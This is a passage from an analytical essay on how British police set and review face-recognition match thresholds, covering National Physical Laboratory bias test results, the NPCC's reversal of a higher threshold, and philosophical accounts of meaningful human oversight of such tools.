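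A similar dispute surrounds the Metropolitan Police's NEC software. An earlier National Physical Laboratory test found significantly more false positives for Black people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory's Tony Mansfield told MPs he believed police did not use such low settings. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes Pete Fussey, a professor who has advised the government on the technology, as saying that the test does not support the force's claims that there is no bias. Both men may be right, since a setting that produces very few errors gives testers little data for comparing error rates across racial groups.

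The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in London's 2024–25 false alerts were Black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18 if the share were half, but less than one time in 10,000 if it were a fifth.

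### When almost every alert is right

Much of the objection does not apply to London's current system, because its error rates are low. When 99.5% of alerts are right, an officer who speaks briefly to everyone the system picks out is acting sensibly, even without knowing how the software works. Witness descriptions are rarely that accurate. The Metropolitan Police says that officers did not stop four of the ten people in the false alerts and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. It arrested none of them.

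The main weakness in this answer is that the low rate depends on choices the officer does not control. At the College's maximum rate, three million faces would have produced about 3,000 false alerts instead of ten. Managers who lowered the threshold, lengthened the watchlist or moved the cameras could make alerts much less reliable without changing what officers see.

Rare errors can also be serious for the person concerned. The South West Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

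A correct alert means only that the person is on the list. London's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, so more than half led to no arrest. Some people are on the list because they must obey court-imposed conditions, and the officer has to find out whether they have broken any. Under Western Australia's rule, an alert alone is not grounds to arrest anyone or use police powers.

The low rates for live systems are also a poor guide to retrospective searches like the one that led to Choudhury's arrest. That search covered a database about a thousand times the size of a London watchlist. It was also meant to suggest a name for an unknown burglar, who might not have been in the database.

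To weigh a live alert, an officer would need to know how often alerts with similar scores have been right at that threshold, with a comparable watchlist and in similar places. The officer would also need to know how many past alerts that figure is based on, and whether there is evidence that the system errs more often for people like the person in front of them. The officer should also know how old and clear the watchlist photograph is, and why the person pictured is on the list. Most of this would fit beside the match in two lines, such as "190 of the last 200 alerts at this score were correct" and "photograph taken in 2019". A force that keeps good records could supply the first line without revealing how the software works.

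## What a reviewer needs for the review to be meaningful

An officer would learn much more about an alert from two lines of text beside the match, but information is only part of the argument's fourth premise, which is that meaningful review requires some understanding of the choices and uncertainties in a tool, or some power over them. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to specify more exactly what people need to control or check a machine. Not all of them think the person who receives the output is the one who needs it.

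### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that a person in the loop can still control very little, for example if they only press a button when a light comes on. In their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions.

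The tracking condition requires a system, which can include the people and procedures around a machine, to respond to both the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and the relevant facts. If the relevant facts had been different, the outcome should have been different too. One example of failure is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but had actually learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

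The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

For a face alert, tracking means that officers would leave alone a stranger who merely looked like the suspect. The arrangement failed that test when officers arrested Choudhury. The Metropolitan Police did better with the four people whom officers decided not to stop after false alerts. Tracking also covers the reasons for a search. If a force still searches a photograph it should have deleted, the system does not follow the law, however accurate the software is.

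Tracing may be harder to satisfy. An engineer at the vendor may know how often the software errs but regard each arrest as the officer's responsibility. The officer knows that people will hold her responsible for the arrest but may think a match proves more than it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the military version, in which programmers who know a weapon's limits leave the decisions to commanders who overestimate it. In each case, no one person has the understanding that tracing requires, of both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use, which leaves a responsibility gap.

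On this account, a system can track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. The person who satisfies the tracing condition could be a manager, instead of the officer, who chose the threshold, knows the test results and accepts responsibility for what follows. A face search could then be under meaningful human control even if the officer knew nothing about thresholds. This counts against premise 4, but it doesn't help a force that defends its tool by pointing to the officer, because on this view the force should name the manager.

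### Four conditions for the reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look instead at the individual who does the checking. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. In their view, a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
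- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the courses of action open to her and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome, so the paper summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

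An officer standing near a live camera has causal power over whether to stop the person, which matters a great deal, but none over the threshold or the wanted people the cameras missed. The Hampshire officers who went to Choudhury's door had less power in practice, because another force had already decided that he was a suspect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", where a person seems able to intervene but cannot change anything. The Hampshire officers' position was not quite that bad, since they could have made a call before taking him away.

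For epistemic access, reviewers need only know enough to achieve their aims. The order in which they learn things also matters. People who see a score first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so one remedy is to withhold the output until they have formed their own view. That could work for a custody officer assessing a detainee, but it is much harder in a face search, where the investigator has nobody in mind until the software returns a face.

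Good software can make the remaining conditions harder to meet. At London's recent error rate, officers would deal with about 200 alerts for every false one, and they could reasonably stop looking hard for something so rare, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". An officer's intentions can also conflict, because the officer who is supposed to protect passers-by from a bad match is also there to catch suspects. If officers have to write a report when they depart from the output but not when they follow it, even a conscientious officer has a reason to follow it.

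Telling reviewers to check everything is a poor way to make review meaningful. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were happier with approaches such as learning where the system was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were about designing screens and did not measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that knowing where errors cluster helps reviewers more than a general instruction to be careful.

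All four conditions describe the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a survey of research on human oversight, adds that oversight also depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the available interventions work. Even a rested, willing and well-trained officer will struggle to detect errors if she has nothing to check the output against.

### Breath tests, DNA and speed cameras

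The roadside breath test is one of many cases in which police officers rely on settings that other people chose. Detectives act on DNA matches without knowing how a laboratory decides that two profiles agree, and officers enforce theft laws they did not write. If premise 4 makes review of a face alert meaningless, it seems to make most ordinary police work meaningless too, which almost nobody believes.

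The comparison is good, but these tools differ in important ways. The table shows the usual position in England and Wales for the first three, alongside a face alert and a risk score.

| | Was the setting chosen publicly? | Is the error rate known and stable? | Is there an independent confirming test? | Can the person contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath test | Yes, by Parliament | Yes, if the device is calibrated | Yes, on another machine at the police station | Yes, in court |
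| DNA match | Partly, through published forensic standards | Mostly for chance matches, less so for laboratory mistakes | Yes, a fresh sample and evidence other than DNA | Yes, in court, with an expert |
| Speed camera | The limit is public, but police choose how far over it to act | Yes, if the device is calibrated | Often, from timed photographs | Yes, in court |
| Face alert | Often not, though some forces publish it | Known for some systems, but changes with threshold, watchlist and place | Yes, such as identity documents or an alibi | On the spot if the officer listens, otherwise afterwards |
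| Risk score | Seldom | Changes with the population and over time | Not for the forecast itself | With difficulty |

Parliament set the drink-driving limit at 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, and driving above it is itself the offence. Moving that limit changes who is breaking the law, whereas moving a face-matching threshold doesn't change who is wanted, only how many people who aren't wanted the police stop. The main value judgment in the breath test is how much alcohol is too much, and Parliament made it in public. The device also has a margin of error, which police have traditionally allowed for by not charging drivers who are only just over the limit.

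DNA is closer to a retrospective face search, since both can match a trace left by an unknown person to a name in a database. The main advantage of DNA is that a laboratory can say how rare a profile is, whereas an investigator cannot get a comparable figure from a similarity score alone. If an unrelated person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a search of 19 million people would produce a chance match about once in 50 searches. A match would therefore be powerful evidence, but chance matches would still be common enough to justify looking for more.

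The face alert has surprisingly good confirming tests. A passport or a call to an employer tests a person's identity without using his face in the database, whereas a second breath sample measures the same thing again. But procedure normally ensures that the breath test is repeated, while confirming a face alert depends on the officer's judgment. A driver who fails at the roadside normally gives further samples at the station before any charge, whether or not the constable understands why. The guidance on face searches also calls for corroboration, but inspectors found that investigators did not always obtain it.

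An official reviewing a risk score can check the inputs and may find, for example, that the file contains somebody else's conviction. But the official cannot check whether a man will commit an offence next year. If the official keeps him in custody because of the score, nobody will find out what he would have done if released, so any error in the prediction may never be discovered.

A person can correct a false face match much more easily than a high risk score. Someone wrongly matched by a camera is often the person best able to prove the error, and the documents that Shaun Thompson showed officers in London should have resolved his case quickly. Someone with a high risk score has no document that disproves a forecast. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system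 and neglecting whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. For face alerts, this neglect also wastes a ready source of the evidence the officer needs.

### How much of the premise survives

The comparison shows that premise 4 is false in its broad form. Reviewers can catch a factual error without understanding the designers' choices if there is an independent test and either the procedure requires it or they know to use it. They also need the time and authority to act on the result. Where no such test exists, as with a forecast, the premise is much more plausible. To decide how much weight to give a score she cannot check, an official needs to know what it measures and how often it has been wrong for similar people.

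So premise 4 is strong for risk scores and modest for face alerts. But even for face alerts, an identity check catches only mistakes about identity. If a force has wrongly put someone on a watchlist, his passport will confirm the match and the wrong outcome will go ahead. To stop it, the officer would have to know why the person is on the list and be free to reject that reason as inadequate.

Of the four questions, the one about an independent test matters most to whether the officer's review can work. A stable error rate helps her decide how carefully to look. Public choice of the setting doesn't help her recognise a stranger, but it affects whether she may treat the setting as settled, as she does the criminal law. That depends on who made the choice, which is the subject of premise 3.

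### From street level to system level

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that much public policy is really made by the officials who deal with the public, whom he called street-level bureaucrats. Teachers, welfare workers and police officers have to interpret rules that never quite fit the case, and their habits and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

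Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers were moving this power elsewhere. One of their examples was the Dutch student grant system, where officials had once had enormous freedom to decide who was poor and gifted enough for a grant. They sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

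Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating a step meant standardising it, which left officials less discretion. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a screen-level bureaucracy, where officials still meet the public but work through fixed forms and decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software makes nearly all the decisions, and system analysts and software designers hold the discretion.

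Policing has only partly made this shift. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* that Dutch officers on the street still have considerable discretion, so the two kinds of power exist side by side. To find out how the newer kind works, the researchers interviewed 21 of the force's data professionals, who design and manage its algorithms, and observed four of their online meetings.

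These employees had a great deal of freedom. Projects often lacked clear goals, and managers who did not understand the technology tended to accept whatever the data professionals suggested. The researchers focused on how employees decided that a system was good enough to pilot or introduce, which all of them would eventually have to do. Twelve of the 21 conceded that they usually had no benchmark for this. One had built a dashboard that turned green when a program was accurate enough. When the researchers asked how he had chosen the threshold, he said that data scientists "just kinda make up" such things.

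Most of the people building the systems knew about the official ethical guidelines but did not use them regularly. None could recall checking their interpretation of the rules with a privacy officer or lawyer before building it into a system. Fest and colleagues found that these people distanced themselves from responsibility in four ways. Some said that they rarely worked directly with citizens, and others that a project was only an experiment or that it was too early to think about values. The most common explanation, which 85% gave, was that responsibility was spread across a complicated organisation in which others would catch mistakes and a human would make the final decision.

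This supports premise 3 but suggests that "choices" is too deliberate a word. Someone other than the officer decided what counted as good enough, sometimes without much idea of how to do it. The findings also show how the expectation of human review can make people less careful at earlier stages. British police forces defended a lower face-matching threshold by saying that operators would make the decision, and Dutch developers were reassured by the same thought. If the officer assumes that the experts have tested the tool properly, the officer and the experts are each relying on a check that the other may not have made.

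The study is small and covers one force's own staff. Commercial vendors might be more careful because they have contracts to meet, or less careful because they are further from the police. The Dutch force has explicitly committed to ethical practice, so it is unlikely to be among the worst.

### The case for deciding centrally

This is not a reason to return the choices to officers. The girl with the smaller grant was harmed by the kind of discretion that a fixed rule removes. A central setting treats similar cases alike and leaves less room for an official's prejudices. Critics can also challenge that one decision, instead of thousands made by individual officers, most of them unrecorded.

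Central choices have a matching weakness, because a bad setting consistently affects everyone who passes through the system, whereas a prejudiced official harms only the people who come to her desk. Programmers could have added the rule about sewing to the grants software as easily as they could have removed it.

In the legal tradition that Bovens and Zouridis describe, central rules are acceptable because of how they are made. Under the continental European principle of legality, officials may intervene in people's lives on the basis of general rules that the state has already made public. Putting rules into law involves elected representatives and lets citizens know what to expect. The drink-driving limit easily meets this standard, but a figure that a developer made up to turn a dashboard green does not, and neither does a threshold that police managers agree in private, even if it is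 sensible.

Some settings can't be entirely open, since publishing every detail of a fraud-detection tool would help people evade it. Parliament also doesn't need to vote on each similarity score. But a public body can state how many wrongful stops it will accept to find one more wanted person, and doing so wouldn't help anyone avoid a camera. Without a statement like this, the claim that one body can be held to account is mostly theoretical, because critics don't know what that body decided.

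### Blame and the nearest human

When nobody has openly taken responsibility for a tool's settings, people tend to blame a bad outcome on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, blaming a human operator who had limited control over the technology protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

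Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators inferred the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made things worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

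Elish describes a similar case, the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to monitoring a computer suddenly had to fly the plane. Much of the coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft.

She does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. She also writes about how the public, mainly in America, assigns blame, not about who is legally liable.

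Thames Valley Police's public account of Choudhury's arrest has some features of a moral crumple zone. By saying that the arrest rested on the officers' own visual assessment, the force shifted responsibility for the decision from the software to the people who had looked at its result. The comparison is imperfect, because the force's letter to Choudhury admitted that the software might have been biased. The officers also had far more control than the pilots, who had less than five minutes and many alarms sounding. Police had time to telephone Choudhury's employer, and they deserve part of the blame for not doing so.

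The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility suggest dividing the rest of the responsibility according to what each person had the power to change and was in a position to understand. The investigators would answer for deciding to send officers to the door before checking the alibi. Others would answer for the threshold, the contents of the database and the amount of training, but none of them had to explain themselves to Choudhury.

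## Who sets the threshold for police face searches in Britain

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which the heads of British police forces agree national policy, set the threshold used in the search that led to Choudhury's arrest, and nobody was obliged to tell him that. The Home Office buys the software for the Police National Database, and the NPCC decides how high a similarity score must be before the software reports a possible match. In late 2024 the NPCC raised the threshold after learning that the results were racially biased, then lowered it again when forces complained. This is the clearest documented British case of a police body choosing between kinds of error and relying on human review to catch the errors it had accepted.

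That one setting affects about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office. Some forces also have their own systems. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that Metropolitan Police staff told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, that they search the national database only when the force's internal system finds nothing.

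### What the laboratory measured

The evidence of bias comes from a test that the Home Office commissioned in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The later Corsight test used the same volunteers. In both tests, testers searched about 180,000 custody photographs, sometimes with a picture of the volunteer among them and sometimes without.

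The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one face above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. At these rates, about one in 18 searches for Black people who were not in the database would return at least one wrong person, compared with about one in 2,500 for white people.

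The demographic groups in these percentages are those of the person in the search image. The percentages don't measure the share of matches that are wrong, or the chance that a Black person in the database will become a suspect. The person in the search image is usually the unknown offender, who loses nothing from a false match. The person at risk is somebody else whose custody photograph looks similar. Most of the wrong faces in the test, though not all, belonged to the same demographic group as the face in the search image.

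The rates also depend heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Correct match returned | False positives, all | Black | Asian | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

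At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced false positives about 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.7 the ratio fell to about five, but the results were much worse, because nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a match. The ratio alone can therefore make a lower threshold look fairer than it is.

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for white volunteers differed from the rates for Black and Asian volunteers by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between Black and Asian volunteers was not statistically significant. The rate for white volunteers is imprecise because it is based on about one false positive across all their searches.

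These rates may be a poor guide to real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. The national database, with its 19 million photographs, is also about 100 times the size of the test database. It therefore contains far more strangers who could resemble the person in the image, and false positives at the same setting could be much more common. The gap between groups could also differ, because the test database held equal numbers of Black, Asian and white faces. A real database with a larger share of white faces would contain more lookalikes for white suspects, which might narrow the gap. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

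### Raised and lowered within weeks

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the search image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. After forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave them little of use, the NPCC restored the old threshold.

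Earlier tests had shown signs of a problem. The Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men.

The sources differ on the dates. Wilding and Boffey write that the NPCC reversed its decision "the following month". Biometric Update, summarising the police inspectorate's report of November 2026, says that the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. Both accounts can be right if the NPCC raised the threshold in October. Chiefs would then have heard about the bias in September and about the new setting in November. If the NPCC raised the threshold in September, Wilding and Boffey's wording would put the reversal in October, which conflicts with the inspectorate's date. The higher threshold probably lasted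 only a few weeks.

Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the NPCC, defended the decision in a statement quoted by the online magazine DESIblitz. She said that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had acted to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and that this illustrated "the balance that must be struck". She thus openly acknowledged that setting the threshold involves a value judgment, and that the NPCC had given great weight to the risk of missing an offender.

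However, the Home Office published the laboratory's results only in December 2025, more than a year late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that her office had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) shows that the regulator was still discussing the matter with the Home Office in March.

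The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office has said that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the test database more than 99% of the time. The laboratory's results suggest that this means a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The widely quoted rates of 5.5%, 4.0% and 0.04% are the test results for a threshold of 0.8. At 0.75, the rates are 23.7%, 18.6% and 2.4%.

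### What happened to the correct matches

At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% would cut the number of searches returning a possible match from about 14,000 to about 3,500. The other 10,500 would return nothing, but a possible match may be the wrong person, so some of those searches would have lost only a false lead. The fall therefore doesn't show how many offenders the higher threshold would have let escape.

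The published percentages are consistent with either a serious loss of correct leads or no loss at all. If half of the original 14,000 searches had put forward the right person, at most 3,500 of those 7,000 correct leads could remain after the change, so police would lose at least 3,500 a month. If only a quarter had put forward the right person, the higher threshold could in principle have kept every correct lead and removed only mistakes.

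The laboratory's test gives some reason to think that many of the lost results were wrong. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed only about seven correct matches in every 100. If the same were true of real searches, the number with a possible match could have fallen by three-quarters only if most of the lost results were false. But a blurred picture of the right person may score much lower than a clear one, so a strict threshold could discard far more correct matches in practice than in the test.

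The NPCC could have settled this by checking what investigators had learned about each person in a sample of the results that disappeared. It could also have tried an intermediate setting, such as 0.85, at which the software in the test still found 97.4% of the people it should have and false positives fell to 0.2%. Neither Wilding and Boffey nor Biometric Update mentions such a follow-up or an intermediate setting.

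Pete Fussey, the professor who disputed the Metropolitan Police's claims about bias, asked whether facial recognition is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. That would be true if most of the lost matches were correct. If most were wrong, the lower threshold mainly gave investigators more innocent people to rule out, and its usefulness to the police is also doubtful.

### Why forces thought a lower threshold was safe

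The police had a respectable argument for the lower setting, since human review can remove false positives but cannot recover misses. When a serious offender is at large and a trained operator will check every result, it may be sensible to return more faces and rely on the operator to remove the mistakes. A missed rapist may attack someone else, whereas a false candidate whom the operator rejects at a desk will never know about it.

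This argument works only if the people checking the results remove enough of the mistakes. Their job is also harder because the wrong faces most likely to pass the threshold are those that most resemble the suspect. Even if the checks are equally good for every group, the software's bias will remain. If operators reject nine out of ten wrong faces for every group, but the software puts forward many more wrong faces in searches for Black women, more of the remaining mistakes will come from those searches.

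The laboratory tested only the software, not this safeguard, and stated that any reduction of bias by operators was outside the scope of its evaluation.

Officials nevertheless relied on the human check when they published the results. The Home Office said visual checks by operators and investigators had been in place before the test, and police reissued training and guidance to remind users of them. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that there was "human involvement in every step of the process". The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm and asked for an independent inspection. In the meantime, the search results remained biased, and it was up to operators and investigators to prevent the bias from affecting anyone.

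### What the reviewers knew

HMICFRS inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, well over a year after the NPCC had restored the lower threshold. They found that the people the policy relied on often lacked the knowledge it required. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence that can suggest a line of inquiry, not evidence of who committed the offence. The difference matters most before an arrest, when an investigator who thinks the match proves identity has little reason to look for an alibi.

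According to Biometric Update, less experienced investigators were more likely both to request searches and to misunderstand the limits of a match.

The Home Office survey of database users supports the same conclusion. A third of respondents were wrong or unsure about a match's legal status, and they were among the trained users whom the Home Office had described as a safeguard. A larger group recalled no recent training. They may have read the reissued guidance without counting it as training, but even then, many users had not absorbed or remembered one of its most important points.

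Operators can also make a search less reliable before there is a result to review. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays press coverage of the inspection, says that some users uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

A force could discover such mistakes by auditing its searches, and national rules require each one to examine 1% of its records. LBC gives the NPCC's figures for the 43 forces in England and Wales:

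| Audit position | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces had shown that they did what the rules ask. Some of the 22 may have carried out audits without reporting them properly, but national police bodies could not know whether they had. These bodies were relying on human review in every force, though most forces had given them no evidence that anyone was checking how well it worked.

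Inspectors found only a few cases of over-reliance, which is somewhat reassuring because a widespread problem should have produced more. But the inspection was limited, and an unrecorded search leaves little trace. Big Brother Watch highlighted the finding that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so people could become suspects without a documented reason.

### Wrongful arrests and the replacement software

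The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. To do so, they would have needed to know why the software put a person forward, what the operator and investigator then did, and whether a less biased system would have returned the same face. A bias that appears only in averages cannot be seen in one case and might be found by examining many, but forces often lacked the information to judge even how effectively they used the technology.

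According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Choudhury was arrested about two months later. Big Brother Watch also mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in London, whose case reached court. The lack of reports by November was weak evidence that human review was working, because forces with poor records and few audits might not have recognised a wrongful arrest as a facial recognition error.

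The same lack of information weakens the case for the lower threshold. In 2024, forces argued that the higher threshold made the technology much less effective. Two years later, inspectors found that forces generally could not clearly show that the technology had improved their performance. It may well have done so, and Kathryn Stone, the inspector who presented the findings, said it had transformed the identification of suspects by giving officers results in seconds. But the NPCC had accepted a known bias for a benefit that forces could not measure.

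Better software could reduce false positives without losing as many correct matches. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the vendor had already developed more advanced algorithms than the one in the national database. If those algorithms were as much of an improvement as the vendor suggests, the NPCC faced such a difficult trade-off between false positives and missed matches partly because the Home Office had not upgraded.

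The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. It says police can use the algorithm at settings where the results do not vary significantly between demographic groups. Somebody must still choose one of those settings and resist pressure to change it. The Home Office expected the replacement to be operational in 2026, but LBC reported in November that it was still on trial. The inspectors want the new national system and mandatory training for it in place by December 2027, more than three years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

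### Who sets the threshold for live cameras

Live facial recognition has no national threshold. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, and each sets its own threshold with advice from national bodies. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police used a minimum of 0.6 until July 2024 and has used 0.64 since. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and an officer who wants to go lower must fully justify it in the application. In late 2024 the MP Dawn Butler pointed out that police could lower their thresholds without judicial oversight.

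Both numbers refer to NEC's NeoFace software. The vendor's default was 0.6, and the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software, published in 2023, gave forces a reason to set it slightly higher. ID Tech Wire reported that the laboratory had found racial bias at lower settings, but only one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64. A force that chose 0.64 could therefore say that the test had found no false positives at that setting.

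A test that found no false positives at a threshold of 0.64 cannot show whether false positive rates differ between groups, and London's cameras have since produced false positives at that setting. ID Tech Wire therefore went too far in concluding that 0.64 completely eliminates the possibility of demographic bias.

Forces have thus accepted a demanding threshold for live cameras after rejecting one for database searches. A likely reason is that false positives have different consequences for forces in the two systems. A false live alert sends an officer towards a stranger in a public street, where campaigners may be filming. An operator can dismiss a false database match at a desk, so only those that pass the check become visible. Forces can also choose where to put a live camera, whereas an investigator has to use whatever picture of the offender exists, so a strict threshold may reject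 more correct matches in database searches.

The public can also find out more about live systems than about retrospective ones. The Metropolitan Police publishes its live threshold for each deployment, but the NPCC would not reveal the setting for a database that every force uses. The ICO's November 2026 audit of the Metropolitan Police gave both technologies an overall rating of "reasonable" assurance, but its three urgent recommendations all concerned retrospective searches.

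### Why Essex paused

Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, paused its deployments after a University of Cambridge study found that the system was significantly better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than people from any other group. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* explains that the force had commissioned two independent studies, this one and another from the National Physical Laboratory. Neither found that the system falsely identified a disproportionate number of people from any group. The force paused to investigate and to wait for the laboratory's results, which arrived three months later.

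The disparity meant that a Black man on the watchlist was more likely to set off an alert than a white man or a woman who was also on it, not that the cameras were stopping more innocent Black men. Enforcement was still unequal, because wanted people from other groups were more likely to pass undetected. Essex paused its cameras because they were better at finding wanted people from some groups than others, whereas the NPCC had gone back to a threshold at which the software was known to suggest the wrong people more often for some groups. Pausing was easier for Essex because it affected only one force's cameras, not a service that every force relied on.

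The laboratory also found that Corsight's software did best at recognising Black men, but did not consider the difference statistically significant. It judged the system equitable at thresholds of 60 and 65 as well as at 55. Essex then asked Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, to help interpret the two studies. He advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional operational need. He also said the results did not support setting it above 55, because the cameras might miss offenders who were a threat to the public. The force could have lowered the threshold to 51, but he thought a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

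Test results alone cannot rule out a threshold above 55, as Jeffrey's argument implies. They show how many wanted people a higher threshold would miss and how many false alerts it would avoid. Someone then has to judge how much each matters, and in this case a scientist offered a view on that too.

The earlier example of 50,000 passers-by, 20 of them on a watchlist, gives a rough idea of the value judgement that a threshold of 55 implies. Lowering the threshold to 50 would find about 0.4 more wanted people on average and add about 17 false alerts, or roughly 40 for each extra person found. Raising it to 60 would miss about 0.6 more people and avoid six or seven false alerts, or roughly ten for each extra person missed. Choosing 55 over both therefore makes sense if missing a wanted person is between about ten and 40 times as bad as a false alert. Both limits are uncertain because the laboratory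 saw so few errors, and they would differ in another crowd. Many people might accept a ratio in that range if a false alert led only to a short conversation.

After the review, Essex kept its threshold at 55, the setting it had used since August 2024. The review led the force to revise its policies and procedures, and Corsight told the force that it had reduced the disparity and was working on further improvements. In its statement, the force said it was confident in operating at 55 and would keep monitoring the results, but it gave no date for resuming face searches on the streets.

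The ICO says that every force should routinely test for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by who is on a watchlist. Essex Police does not normally collect demographic data about its watchlists because, it says, it fills them from crime data and intelligence without considering personal characteristics. The force examined what happened after past alerts and found no sign of a disparity between groups. But without demographic data about the people on the lists, it would struggle to tell whether the cameras had been finding people from different groups equally well.

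## Whether a human check catches false face matches

Police chiefs lowered the threshold for the national database on the untested assumption that people would catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have tested similar checks, mostly with students and volunteers, and their results generally support premise 5, that officers do not in practice make up for what they can't see or control. People who compare a suspect's face with the faces a search returns make many mistakes, and they make more when the software has already given a wrong answer.

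### Why the second look is not independent

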